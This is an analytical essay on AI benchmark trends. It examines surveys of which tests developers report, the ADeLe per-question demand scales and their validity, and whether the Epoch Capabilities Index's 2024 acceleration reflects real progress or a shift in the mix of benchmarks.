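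The one exception in their own list is ECLeKTic, from 2025. They put it under reading comprehension, but it tests whether knowledge transfers from one language to another and gives the solver no passage to read.

The table below counts the tests on their list by type and by the year they give for each.

| Type | 2023 or earlier | 2024 or 2025 | Share of earlier tests | Share of newer tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
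| Common sense and logic | 1 | 0 | 6% | 0% |
| Reading comprehension | 2 | 1 | 11% | 3% |
| General knowledge | 3 | 4 | 17% | 12% |
| Mathematics | 3 | 5 | 17% | 15% |
| Multimodal | 6 | 7 | 33% | 21% |
| Programming | 1 | 6 | 6% | 18% |
| Specific to language models | 2 | 11 | 11% | 32% |
| All | 18 | 34 | | |

Five types gained more tests in 2024 and 2025 than in all the earlier years combined, but only programming and the skills specific to language models make up a larger share of the newer tests. The share of mathematics hardly changed. Small differences in share mean little because there are so few tests that each one in the earlier group accounts for almost 6 percentage points.

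Categories like these make it hard to check Lewis's claim that the new benchmarks are mostly about maths, coding and multistep reasoning, though he was not writing about this list. Mathematics and programming account for only 11 of the 34 newer tests, so at least seven of the other 23 would have to require multistep reasoning for his claim to hold here. This is plausible, since one of them, Graphwalks, has models follow connections through a very large graph. But Deveci and Ataman put Graphwalks in the same category as SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that test recall, and that category grew the most.

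The table probably understates the move away from reading comprehension. It includes an older test only if one of the three developers still reported it for the models in the study, which go back no further than GPT-3.5. SQuAD, RACE and HotpotQA are missing.

Tests of the same type can also change over time. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) argues that multimodal tests have moved from recognition to reasoning. An early test might require a model to detect a cat in a picture, while a later one might require it to explain why a person looks surprised. The paper makes a historical argument and does not measure the change. If it is right, multimodal tests could demand more reasoning even as their share falls.

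### Which tests developers drop

The mix also changes when developers stop reporting a test. Deveci and Ataman found that developers often report a test less, or drop it, once their models do well on it. They counted a test as surpassed if any model from the three families had reached 80% accuracy, and 27 of the 52 tests met that threshold.

Most of the surpassed tests were in common sense, mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Few models had passed 80% on the tests of programming or skills specific to language models. If developers drop the tests they have surpassed, the mix of tests will shift further toward programming and tool use. Average reasoning demand would not necessarily rise, because they would also drop mathematics tests.

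Of the 25 tests that no model had surpassed, 15 were from 2025 and eight from 2024. The other two were older tests based on video. Deveci and Ataman list 34 tests released before 2025. Models had surpassed 24 of these, or 71%, but only half of those from 2024. These figures do not support their conclusion that models had surpassed nearly all the tests released before 2025. Models have probably surpassed more of the tests since. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that Claude Mythos had scored 80% on Graphwalks, where earlier scores had been below 40%.

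A fixed threshold can give a very different result from the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, which depends on how close together the top scores are. On LiveBench, a regularly updated test, the top five models scored roughly 79%, within about 1 point of each other. Its index is 0.99, so LiveBench counts as highly saturated, but it would not pass the 80% threshold. Conversely, if the best model scored 85% on a test of 1,000 items and the fifth-best scored 60%, the test would pass the threshold, but its index would be below 0.01 because the top models are still easy to tell apart.

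The index can also lag behind changes in which benchmarks developers report. Akhtar and colleagues describe BIG-Bench Hard as unsaturated, although developers had already stopped reporting it. The researchers took their scores from public leaderboards, many of which they acknowledge are out of date.

### What the other two surveys recorded

Akhtar and colleagues chose their 60 benchmarks by starting with 61 reports that major developers, including Meta and Alibaba, released between January 2022 and November 2025. These reports mentioned 190 benchmarks. The researchers kept text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added some from highly cited papers and others to fill gaps in their sample.

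A team of 23 researchers coded the benchmarks, and a second person reviewed each entry. The paper's abstract mentions 14 properties, but its full coding scheme has 17 fields, including release date, number of citations, top five scores, known errors, languages, number of items, answer format and how the test makers created the items. None of the fields records how much reasoning a test requires or how many steps its items take. The closest is a code for the type of input, which separates tasks with several turns or tools from ordinary questions, so a trivia test and a test made up of puzzles could receive the same codes.

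The study therefore shows that a benchmark's age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation, but not whether tests that demand more reasoning last longer. Its list gives some support to Deveci and Ataman's finding about common sense. It includes five well-known common-sense tests (CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, PIQA, SIQA and WinoGrande), all from 2019 or 2020. The absence of more recent ones is weak evidence, though, because newer tests have had less time to appear in five reports.

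*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) covers many more benchmarks, but they are ones researchers publish rather than ones developers are known to use. The review drew on the proceedings of six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. A language model screened out some of the papers and 29 experts reviewed the rest, leaving 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which was reasoning for 18.5% (about 82 benchmarks), alignment for 8.1% and code generation for 5.7%.

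These shares combine all years. Bean and colleagues report how many papers came out each year, but not how what the benchmarks measured changed over time, so their results do not show whether reasoning became more common. Someone could probably work this out from the data they released, but very few of the papers are from the early years. The review also leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, and it ends in 2024, just as the first reasoning models appeared.

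A second expert reviewed 46 of the papers to check the coding. The average kappa across 30 questions was 0.524, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This average does not show how well the experts agreed on what a benchmark measures, which may have been one of the harder questions because they judged almost half of the definitions to be contested.

### What sorting by label cannot show

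A label such as "mathematical reasoning" describes what a test is supposed to measure, and it stays the same even if a model answers the questions from memory. Bean and colleagues point out that models did significantly worse on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, probably because they had seen some of the original questions in training.

Deveci and Ataman noticed that scores on benchmarks of the same type tend to rise and fall together, and suggested that these benchmarks measure overlapping aspects of reasoning. A later study by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, casts doubt on this. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Two capability benchmarks with different labels often produced rankings as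 similar as those from two with the same label.

Tests with the same format sometimes ranked models more similarly than tests with the same label. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests when it was scored for accuracy. If scores on most capability tests rise and fall together, a correlation among reasoning tests is not evidence that they share anything specific to reasoning.

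These results don't show that the tests require the same amount of reasoning, since stronger models may be better at both recall and reasoning. To find out what a test requires, someone has to examine its items. Bean and colleagues recommend this for GSM8K and suggest rating how much each problem depends on reading comprehension and on logical reasoning.

Surveys of developers' reports are also limited to the tests that developers chose to report. A test on which every developer's model did badly might not appear in any report. Developers also report tests of their own, such as Google DeepMind's ERQA and OpenAI's Graphwalks, and Deveci and Ataman's list includes a test even if only one developer reported it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) is stricter, selecting only tests that appear in at least two of five recent release reports, three of them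 from Chinese developers. This rule excludes tests that only one developer favours, but it does not remove the bias toward tests that suit developers in general.

Deveci and Ataman suggest that developers report more tests of programming and tool use because customers use models for these tasks. Many of these tasks take several steps, but commercial interests may explain much of the shift toward them. Whatever its cause, the shift could affect an index that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

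### The old recipe for reasoning tests

The mix is likely to change again, because the usual kind of reasoning test no longer challenges the best models. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the familiar recipe for these tests was obsolete. The tasks used only text, had answers that were easy to grade, and took human experts no more than several hours. The experts could also do them better than models. Epoch proposed that a new test should drop at least one of these four conditions, and gave examples for each:

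- **Text only:** Epoch's staff laid out and labeled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture. They gave models the manual and asked which step first used each part. The top models scored around 40%.
- **Short tasks:** A model could play a long series of games of *Magic: The Gathering*, to see whether it improves with practice as people do. It could also try to write a C compiler as good as the ones programmers use.
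- **Easy grading:** At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions.
- **Human superiority:** A test can use problems that no human has solved, as Epoch's Open Problems does. It can also ask for improvements without an upper limit. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs.

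Dropping a condition does not necessarily make a test demand more reasoning. Longer tasks are the most likely to demand more, because they usually have more steps that depend on one another, but they also test memory. A model could fail the furniture task just by misjudging the shape of a part. A model can make a program faster by trying many changes and keeping those that work, which may take more persistence than inference.

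Human judges can make a problem demand more reasoning without changing the problem itself. In the FrontierMath problem about a sequence and a prime, for example, a model can now skip the proof, but a judge who read the whole solution could require it. Judges can disagree about how good a solution is, though, so the scores would be less reliable.

Epoch considered all four directions far from saturated, but models can still improve quickly on a test that drops one of the conditions. Epoch noted that ARC-AGI and other tests based on video games arguably count as multimodal, yet the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero to high within six months.

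## The ADeLe study: rating each question on fixed scales

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is the most developed method for rating the individual questions in many benchmarks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote rubrics for rating 18 kinds of demand and had a language model apply them to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

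### The scales

The model rates each question separately on every scale. Eleven scales cover general abilities, five cover knowledge, and two cover extraneous features, which make a question harder without requiring more ability. Each question also has an unguessability score, the percentage chance that a guess fails, such as 75% with four answer options. The table further divides the ability scales by how closely they match reasoning demand. This division is a judgement and does not come from Zhou and colleagues.

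| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities closest to reasoning | Logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning; learning and abstraction; critical thinking; identifying relevant information |
| Other abilities | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences (including medicine and law); natural sciences; formal sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
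| Extraneous features | Atypicality; volume; unguessability |

Atypicality is how unlikely a question is to have already appeared on the internet or in a textbook, where a model could have memorised it. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer. Suppose a question consists of ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten are right. This question is much harder than a single addition because there are more chances to make a mistake, but Zhou and colleagues would rate it the same for quantitative reasoning and higher for volume. Extra steps that don't depend on one another therefore don't count as extra reasoning.

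### The levels of logical reasoning

Each scale runs from 0 to 5+, and the rubric describes every level and gives examples. The logical reasoning scale covers deduction, which means applying rules to premises. Here it is in paraphrase, with one of the examples for each level:

| Level | What the solver has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recall or identify something | What is the capital of Austria? |
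| 1 | Apply one obvious rule | If today is Monday, what day is tomorrow? |
| 2 | Draw a simple conclusion from clear premises | All mammals are warm-blooded and all whales are mammals. Are all whales warm-blooded? |
| 3 | Link several statements, some of them negative | Everyone in a red shirt is over 30, and nobody over 30 likes ice cream. Can someone in a red shirt like ice cream? |
| 4 | Work through a long chain of conditions | Put seven albums in recording order so that one is second, another is not last, and three further conditions hold. |
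| 5+ | Handle abstract premises that interact in subtle ways | Cut a convex polygon with 2,019 corners along every diagonal from a corner to the third one along. What is the smallest possible number of pieces? |

Levels on this scale depend more on working out how premises fit together than on carrying out calculations. Calculating the standard deviation of six numbers is also at level 1, even though it takes many operations, because the solver only has to follow a known procedure. The scales also separate different kinds of reasoning. The polygon problem is at the top of the logical scale but only at level 1 on the spatial scale, because a solver does not have to picture the shape moving or changing.

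### What makes the levels absolute

In ADeLe, the rater sets a question's level by comparing it only with the rubric, so a level-3 question stays at level 3 when stronger models appear or the benchmark's other questions change. By contrast, a model's benchmark score depends on which questions the benchmark contains, and most statistical estimates of a question's difficulty depend on which models answered it. The fixed levels make ADeLe attractive for comparing old benchmarks with new ones.

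Zhou and colleagues also wanted level 3 in logic to be comparable with level 3 in chemistry, so they tied the levels to how many people could answer. As a rule of thumb, a question is at level l if a random sample of 10ˡ people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly. (They define l as the highest number for which this is true, but they must mean the lowest, because a larger sample makes a correct answer more likely.) For a level-3 question, the probability p that a random person answers correctly must satisfy 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≥ 0.95, so p is at least about 0.3%. If p were above about 3%, a sample of 100 would be enough, and the question would be at level 2 or lower.

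Some rubric examples do not fit this rule. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The rubric for modelling other minds places predicting where Sally will look at level 4. By the rule, at most about one person in 300 could do this, but most children can by around the age of five. One example at the top of the logical scale asks how five people can each know exactly two others, with no two of them knowing the same pair. A simple solution is to seat them around a table and let each person know both neighbours.

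The levels are therefore fixed, but they do not reliably show how rare the required ability is. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes a way to calibrate them. It takes questions that people have already answered, uses a language model to adjust for differences between those people and the world population, and derives levels from the estimated success rates. This ties the levels more closely to data, although the adjustment adds another judgement by a language model.

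Zhou and colleagues also want level 6 to mean twice the demand of level 3, in the sense that the log-odds of success halve. Log-odds are positive when the chance of success is above 50% and negative when it is below. Halving a positive number never makes it negative, so under this rule a model that usually succeeded on easy questions could never fall below 50% on hard ones. But in the curves they fit to their results, log-odds fall by a fixed amount per level and eventually become negative. It is therefore safer to treat the levels as ordered categories, and to compare benchmarks by the share of questions at level 4 or above rather than by ratios of average levels.

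### Choosing and rating the questions

Zhou and colleagues searched the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences for papers with "bench" in the title, then added some from elsewhere. They kept benchmarks that a program could grade and that GPT-4-level models scored below 75% on. Multiple-choice questions needed at least four options. This left 20 benchmarks from nine papers, divided into 63 tasks. They randomly sampled up to 500 questions per task, for a total of 21,996.

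GPT-4o then checked these questions for wrong official answers, subjectivity and ambiguity, and the researchers removed the 16% that received the worst rating on any of the three. A human reviewed 50 of the questions GPT-4o had flagged as having a wrong official answer, agreed with it on 32% and was unsure about 62%. Some of the discarded questions may simply have been too hard for GPT-4o. After further checks, including one that removed questions whose answers two AI graders could not judge consistently, 16,108 questions remained.

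GPT-4o also rated the demands. For each question and scale, it received the rubric and the question, reasoned step by step, and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. This produced 289,944 ratings, far more than a team of people could practically have managed, since a person usually took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale.

To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors each rated part of a sample of 50 questions per scale, with three people on each question. They discussed large disagreements and settled smaller ones by majority vote, and the researchers compared the resulting consensus with GPT-4o's ratings. The paper reports agreement as r_WG, for which 0.7 is a common threshold. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before their discussion. Agreement between GPT-4o and the human consensus averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied sciences to 0.94 for natural sciences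 and verbal expression. For logical reasoning, the figures were 0.85 among the humans and 0.89 with GPT-4o.

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because r_WG can be high even when raters agree only by chance. The index is 1 minus the variance of the ratings divided by the variance expected if raters chose among all the levels at random, which is (6² − 1)/12, or 2.92, for six levels. If two raters each tossed a coin on every question to choose between levels 3 and 4, they would disagree half the time, but only by one level. The average variance would be 0.25, so r_WG would be 1 − 0.25/2.92, or 0.91, while Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be zero.

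The actual check was more informative than this, because each sample contained at least three questions from every level. Even so, an r_WG of 0.86 does not mean that ADeLe's raters agreed better than the raters of school science or medical questions, whose agreement researchers measured with kappa. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues describe the same figures as Spearman rank correlations. If that description is correct, the evidence of agreement is much stronger, because the coin-tossing raters would have a correlation of about zero.

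### Predicting which questions a model gets right

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should predict a model's successes and failures. Zhou and colleagues gave the questions to 15 models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. For each model, they trained a random forest, a statistical program, to predict success from the 18 ratings and unguessability. They compared the random forests with two programs that used the text of each question. One used the average meaning of its words, and the other was a small Llama model further trained to predict success.

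The table shows the chance that a program assigns a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. The figures are averages weighted toward stronger models.

| New questions come from | ADeLe ratings | Word meanings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Other tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
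| Other benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings had little or no advantage on familiar tasks but a clear advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks. The probabilities predicted from them were also more accurate on those benchmarks, differing from the actual success rate by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained Llama model.

Much of this predictive power has nothing to do with reasoning. The random forest reached 0.64 on unfamiliar benchmarks using only atypicality, volume and unguessability, and 0.73 without those three. The ratings were also less predictive for reasoning models, with 0.71 for o1 on unfamiliar benchmarks compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o.

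Good predictions also don't prove that the logical reasoning scale measures logical reasoning. The ratings would still predict failure if GPT-4o gave high levels on many scales to every question that looked hard. There is some sign that it did, because the levels for abstraction correlate closely with those for logical reasoning and critical thinking, and two of the correlations involving abstraction are above 0.8.

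The models' abilities are better evidence that the scales measure different things. Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. They estimate it using only questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural sciences. Knowledge abilities depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models did clearly better in logical and quantitative reasoning, including some small ones that knew relatively little. If all the scales measured general difficulty, the models' knowledge and reasoning abilities would not have differed in this way.

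### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to check whether benchmarks measure what their makers claim. They looked for two problems. A benchmark lacks specificity if it also makes substantial demands on abilities it is not supposed to test. It lacks sensitivity if its questions cover only a narrow range of levels on the ability it is supposed to test.

The Civil Service Examination, a set of questions from a Chinese exam, is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also make considerable demands on nearly every other ability, except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. The reasoning part of LiveBench, which is supposed to test only logic and spatial reasoning, has the same problem. A low score on either test could reflect a weakness in another ability. Some overlap is unavoidable, because a solver cannot answer a written logic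 question without understanding the text.

TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, which test reasoning about time, had the opposite problem, covering only a narrow range of levels in that ability. A test with nearly all its questions at level 2, for example, can show whether a model has reached that level but not how far beyond it the model is. MMLU-Pro covered a wide range on many scales, while the language part of LiveBench was narrow. OmniMath, which its makers describe as a test of mathematical reasoning, also demanded a high level of knowledge of formal sciences.

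Across all 16,108 questions, most scales had many questions around levels 3 and 4, often with a second group at level 0. A combined score mixes different abilities at different levels, so two models could both score 70% with very different strengths.

### The benchmarks by release date

Zhou and colleagues did not study how demands changed over time, and they published the levels for each benchmark as charts rather than averages. The table below orders the benchmarks by the year their source papers came out, with what Zhou and colleagues wrote about each benchmark's demands.

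| Source | Year | Questions | Subject | Demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 2023 | 1,931 | Admission and civil service exams | Mixed, but low for the GRE and GMAT questions |
| ChemLLMBench | 2023 | 1,723 | Chemistry | High for subject knowledge |
| SciBench | 2023 | 355 | University science | High for subject knowledge |
| TimeBench | 2023 | 3,102 | Time and dates | Low on four of its six benchmarks |
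| LiveBench | 2024 | 291 | Mathematics, reasoning, language and data | Many abilities in the reasoning part |
| MedCalcBench | 2024 | 556 | Medical calculations | High for subject knowledge |
| MMLU-Pro | 2024 | 5,431 | General exam | Mixed, with a wide range |
| OmniMath | 2024 | 1,664 | Olympiad mathematics | High for subject knowledge |
| TruthQuest | 2024 | 1,055 | Puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | High on more abilities than the one it targets |

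All five benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues describe as having uniformly low demands come from 2023 sources. This is very weak evidence of a trend, because four of the five are in one collection about time and dates, and the other 2023 sources include demanding questions in chemistry and science. The sources also cover only two years, and some reuse older questions, such as those from the SAT and LSAT.

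The selection rules also make it harder to compare older benchmarks with newer ones. The researchers excluded benchmarks on which GPT-4 scored 75% or more, which removed many of the tests that models had already mastered, such as MMLU and GSM8K. Their ratings describe MMLU-Pro in detail but do not show whether it requires more reasoning than MMLU, which it replaced.

### Whether a language model can be the judge

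GPT-4o helped choose the questions, rated their demands, graded the answers and was also one of the 15 models tested. Its ratings could reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular. The ratings did predict GPT-4o's successes better than any other model's when the questions came from familiar tasks. But the two programs that worked from the text also predicted GPT-4o best, so its answers may be more predictable in general.

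Zhou and colleagues reply that people understand the rubrics and broadly agree with the ratings, and that predictions from the ratings work on unfamiliar benchmarks. Both points are evidence that the ratings aren't arbitrary. But the human raters had helped develop the method, so they may have interpreted the rubrics more consistently than outsiders would. A stronger test would use raters who had no part in developing the method.

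Later work has used the method without settling this question. *Scales++* (2025) uses GPT-4o's ratings on 16 of the scales, leaving out atypicality and volume, to choose small sets of questions that can stand in for whole benchmarks. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) applied similar rubrics to tendencies such as risk aversion, where too much can be as harmful as too little. They used GPT-4.1 as the rater and found that tendencies and abilities together predicted success better than either alone. Several of these researchers also worked on ADeLe, so the study is not an independent replication.

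The choice of rater matters especially when comparing benchmarks from different years. If GPT-4o rated the older tests and a stronger model rated the newer ones, the stronger model might find easier solutions and assign lower levels. Reasoning demand would then appear to fall even if the newer questions required just as much reasoning. To avoid this, one model would have to rate all the benchmarks, or both would have to rate a shared sample.

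### Questions with more than one solution

GPT-4o is given a question's text but not another model's way of solving it, so its ratings can describe a solution that the other model does not use. Hand labels for reading tests have the same limitation.

The rubrics deal with part of this problem. The spatial reasoning rubric includes an instruction to consider the minimum needed to solve a task, because many problems about shapes can be solved without picturing anything. The logical reasoning rubric has no such instruction. Atypicality and unguessability help account for memorised answers and lucky guesses, but atypicality only estimates whether a question is familiar, because GPT-4o does not check any model's training data.

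### The top of the scale

A rating of 5+ covers level 5 and everything above it. Few ADeLe questions have this rating, and the best models still answered some of them correctly. Several models therefore have estimated abilities above 5, where the scale doesn't separate questions into levels. The scarcity of very hard questions may also partly explain why predictions for o1 were weaker.

This limit matters more for newer tests. If every problem in two tests were rated 5+ for logical reasoning, the tests would have the same rating on that scale even if one were far more demanding. A trend based on these ratings would level off as benchmarks approached the top of the scale, even if their demands kept rising.

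Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric, from 5 to 10+, that raters would apply only to questions already rated 5+, leaving lower ratings unchanged. They also suggest adding questions from harder tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. But levels defined by human success stop working when too few people can solve the questions. By the rule of thumb, only about 2 to 25 people in the world could solve a given level-10 question, and a problem from Epoch's Open Problems that nobody has solved would have no measurable level. To compare such problems, raters would need descriptions of the reasoning involved, and they could only guess what reasoning an unsolved problem will require.

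## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its 2024 acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, combines each model's benchmark scores into a single number. Unlike ADeLe, it uses only the model's overall score on each benchmark. People often use the index to judge how fast AI is improving. Its trend became steeper in 2024. Models may have begun to improve faster, newer benchmarks may have given more weight to the skills in which models were already improving fastest, or both.

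### How the index works

A single benchmark is a poor guide to long trends because, as Epoch AI explains, it separates models only while their scores are between the two extremes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

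C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. As capability rises, the score follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

The higher a benchmark's discrimination (α), the less capability a given rise in score represents. If α = 1, a score of 88% places a model 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and a score of 27% places it 1 unit below, so two models with these scores are 3 units apart. If α = 2, the same scores put them 1.5 units apart.

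A computer program estimates all three values together by finding the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce all the recorded scores. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose model X scores 27% on an older test and model Y scores 88%. Y also takes a newer test and scores 27%, while model Z scores 88% on it. If both tests have α = 1, Z is 3 units above Y and 6 units above X.

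However, Model Y alone can't show whether the newer test has α = 1. If the newer test has α = 2, Z is only 1.5 units above Y, and the formula fits all four scores equally well. Determining the newer test's α requires at least two models of different capability to take both tests. In practice, many such links are missing. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

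The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The relative size of the gaps between models also depends on the chosen curve. The step from 50% to 88% is twice as large as the step from 27% to 50% with the S-shaped curve, but only about 1.65 times as large with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. Ho and colleagues found that both fit the data almost equally well. The exact size of any one improvement is therefore doubtful, but the choice of curve would probably have little effect on the broad trend.

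### The steeper trend

In their own data, Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just below their threshold of 2 for an acceleration. When they simulated data in which progress never sped up, their method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis on the published scale, using models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The best-fitting line bends on 8 April 2024, when progress rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The fit uses only 17 record-setting models, so the size of the change is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier pace. Still, a standard comparison that penalises extra parameters favours the bent line over a straight one by 13.5 to 1.

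Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested the finding on four metrics:

| Metric | What it combines | Faster progress? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Scores on many kinds of benchmark | Yes |
| METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Mostly software tasks | Yes |
| Maths index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and practice problems in the style of AIME, among others | Yes |
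| WeirdML V2 index | Problems in which models write machine-learning programs | No |

The researchers tried eight kinds of curve on each metric: a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line that could bend once, and five curves that steepened over time in different ways. They compared the curves by fitting each one to the earlier data and measuring how well it predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months. They then added one more observation and repeated the process. This makes it harder for a flexible curve to rank first just by fitting past data closely.

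On the first three metrics, the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the other steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so the study is better evidence that progress sped up than of how it sped up. The main results held when the researchers filled in the days between releases, which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. For WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

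The latest figures from Epoch AI use data from 1 September 2026. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

### When the change began

Reasoning models could have caused the acceleration even though the estimated bend, in April 2024, came five months before the first of them. The first analysis forced its two trend lines to meet. If progress jumps and then continues at a faster pace, the later line, extended backward, meets the earlier one before the jump. In the latest data, Epoch's two lines are about 4.7 points apart in mid-September 2024, and the gap shrinks by about 8 points for each year back in time. The lines would therefore cross around February 2024 even if nothing had changed before September.

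A better reason to doubt that reasoning models explain all of the acceleration is that non-reasoning models also sped up. In the scores behind Epoch AI's latest trend, the best non-reasoning score rose only from 126.2 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 126.5 (Claude 3 Opus, February 2024). Over the next year, it rose by 11 points, to 137.6 (GPT-4.5). Their average gain of 6 points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year with one almost as fast as the later trend for reasoning models.

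The flat year may partly reflect a bad estimate of GPT-4's score. Its 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and a version of GPT-4 released three months later scored 121.9. If the original score should have been about 121, non-reasoning models improved by more than 5 points in the first year, and the contrast with the second year is much smaller. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean. Around the same time, developers let models use more computing power to answer questions and relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Some models that Epoch classes as non-reasoning may have benefited from these changes too.

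### Why the axis may have rotated

Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026) offers another explanation. Many new maths, coding and multistep reasoning benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, at about the same time as models trained to reason. Lewis suggests that the index's single axis tilted toward these models' strengths, a change he calls axis rotation. The upper part of the scale would then measure a different mixture of skills from the lower part.

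The tests behind the original index support the first part of this argument. Ho and colleagues list 17 benchmarks from before 2024 and 22 later ones. In a rough sort by subject, only four of the older benchmarks mainly test mathematics or puzzle solving: GSM8K, MATH, BIG-Bench Hard and ARC-AGI. Most of the others test knowledge, language or common sense. About 14 of the 22 newer ones test mathematics, programming or long tasks such as operating a computer or playing a game. The sort is subjective, and GPQA could count as a reasoning test, but reclassifying one or two benchmarks would not erase the change. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning.

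How much a benchmark affects a model's estimated capability depends on how steeply the benchmark's curve rises at the model's position, not on an explicit weight that Epoch could hold fixed as the tests change. The slope is α × score × (1 − score), with the score written as a fraction. With α = 1, it is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.02 at 98%. In a least-squares fit, a benchmark's influence is proportional to the square of the slope if everything else stays fixed, so a benchmark on which the model scores 50% has about 160 times as much influence as one on which it scores 98%.

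As models master the older tests, those tests lose nearly all their influence on new models' scores, and the newer tests automatically gain influence. Ten similar mathematics tests also have more influence together than one. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would make it count about twice as much.

### Two skills that improve steadily

An invented example shows how such a shift could look like an acceleration. Suppose models have only two skills, recall and reasoning. Recall improves by a steady 4 points a year and reasoning by a steady 12. Tests give reasoning a weight of 0.2 for the first two years, then newer tests raise it to 0.7.

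In the first two years, the index rises by 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 points a year. From the third year on, it rises by 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 12 = 9.6 points a year. The table shows total gains since the start, with the newer scale joined to the end of the older one.

| End of year | Gain in recall | Gain in reasoning | Weight on reasoning that year | Gain in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 0.2 | 5.6 |
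| 2 | 8 | 24 | 0.2 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 12 | 36 | 0.7 | 20.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 48 | 0.7 | 30.4 |

The index speeds up by a factor of 1.7, although both skills improve at the same pace throughout. That speedup is close to the factor of 1.85 that Epoch found in its first analysis of the ECI.

A real acceleration could produce exactly the same index, so someone who saw only the index could not tell the two cases apart. Suppose both skills always have a weight of 0.5 and recall still improves by 4 points a year. If reasoning improves by 7.2 points a year at first and by 15.2 later, the index again speeds up from 5.6 to 9.6 points a year.

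### What the fit can correct

The ECI is more complicated than a weighted average, because a shift in skills can change the tests' fitted discrimination. Whether this change corrects properly for the shift depends on which models took both the older and the newer tests.

In one case, these models are a small and a large version of the same system. Suppose the large version is 10 points better at both recall and reasoning. It then leads by 10 points whatever the weights are, so the fit gives both groups of tests the same discrimination. When later models outgrow the older tests, the index depends on the newer tests alone and speeds up from 5.6 to 9.6 points a year, even though neither skill's rate of improvement has changed.

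In another case, only two models took both groups of tests, and they are successive leading models released a year apart. The later one gains 5.6 points on the mixture of skills in the older tests and 9.6 on the mixture in the newer ones. The fit can match both gains by giving the newer tests 1.7 times the discrimination of the older ones. The index then continues to rise by 5.6 points a year, with no false acceleration.

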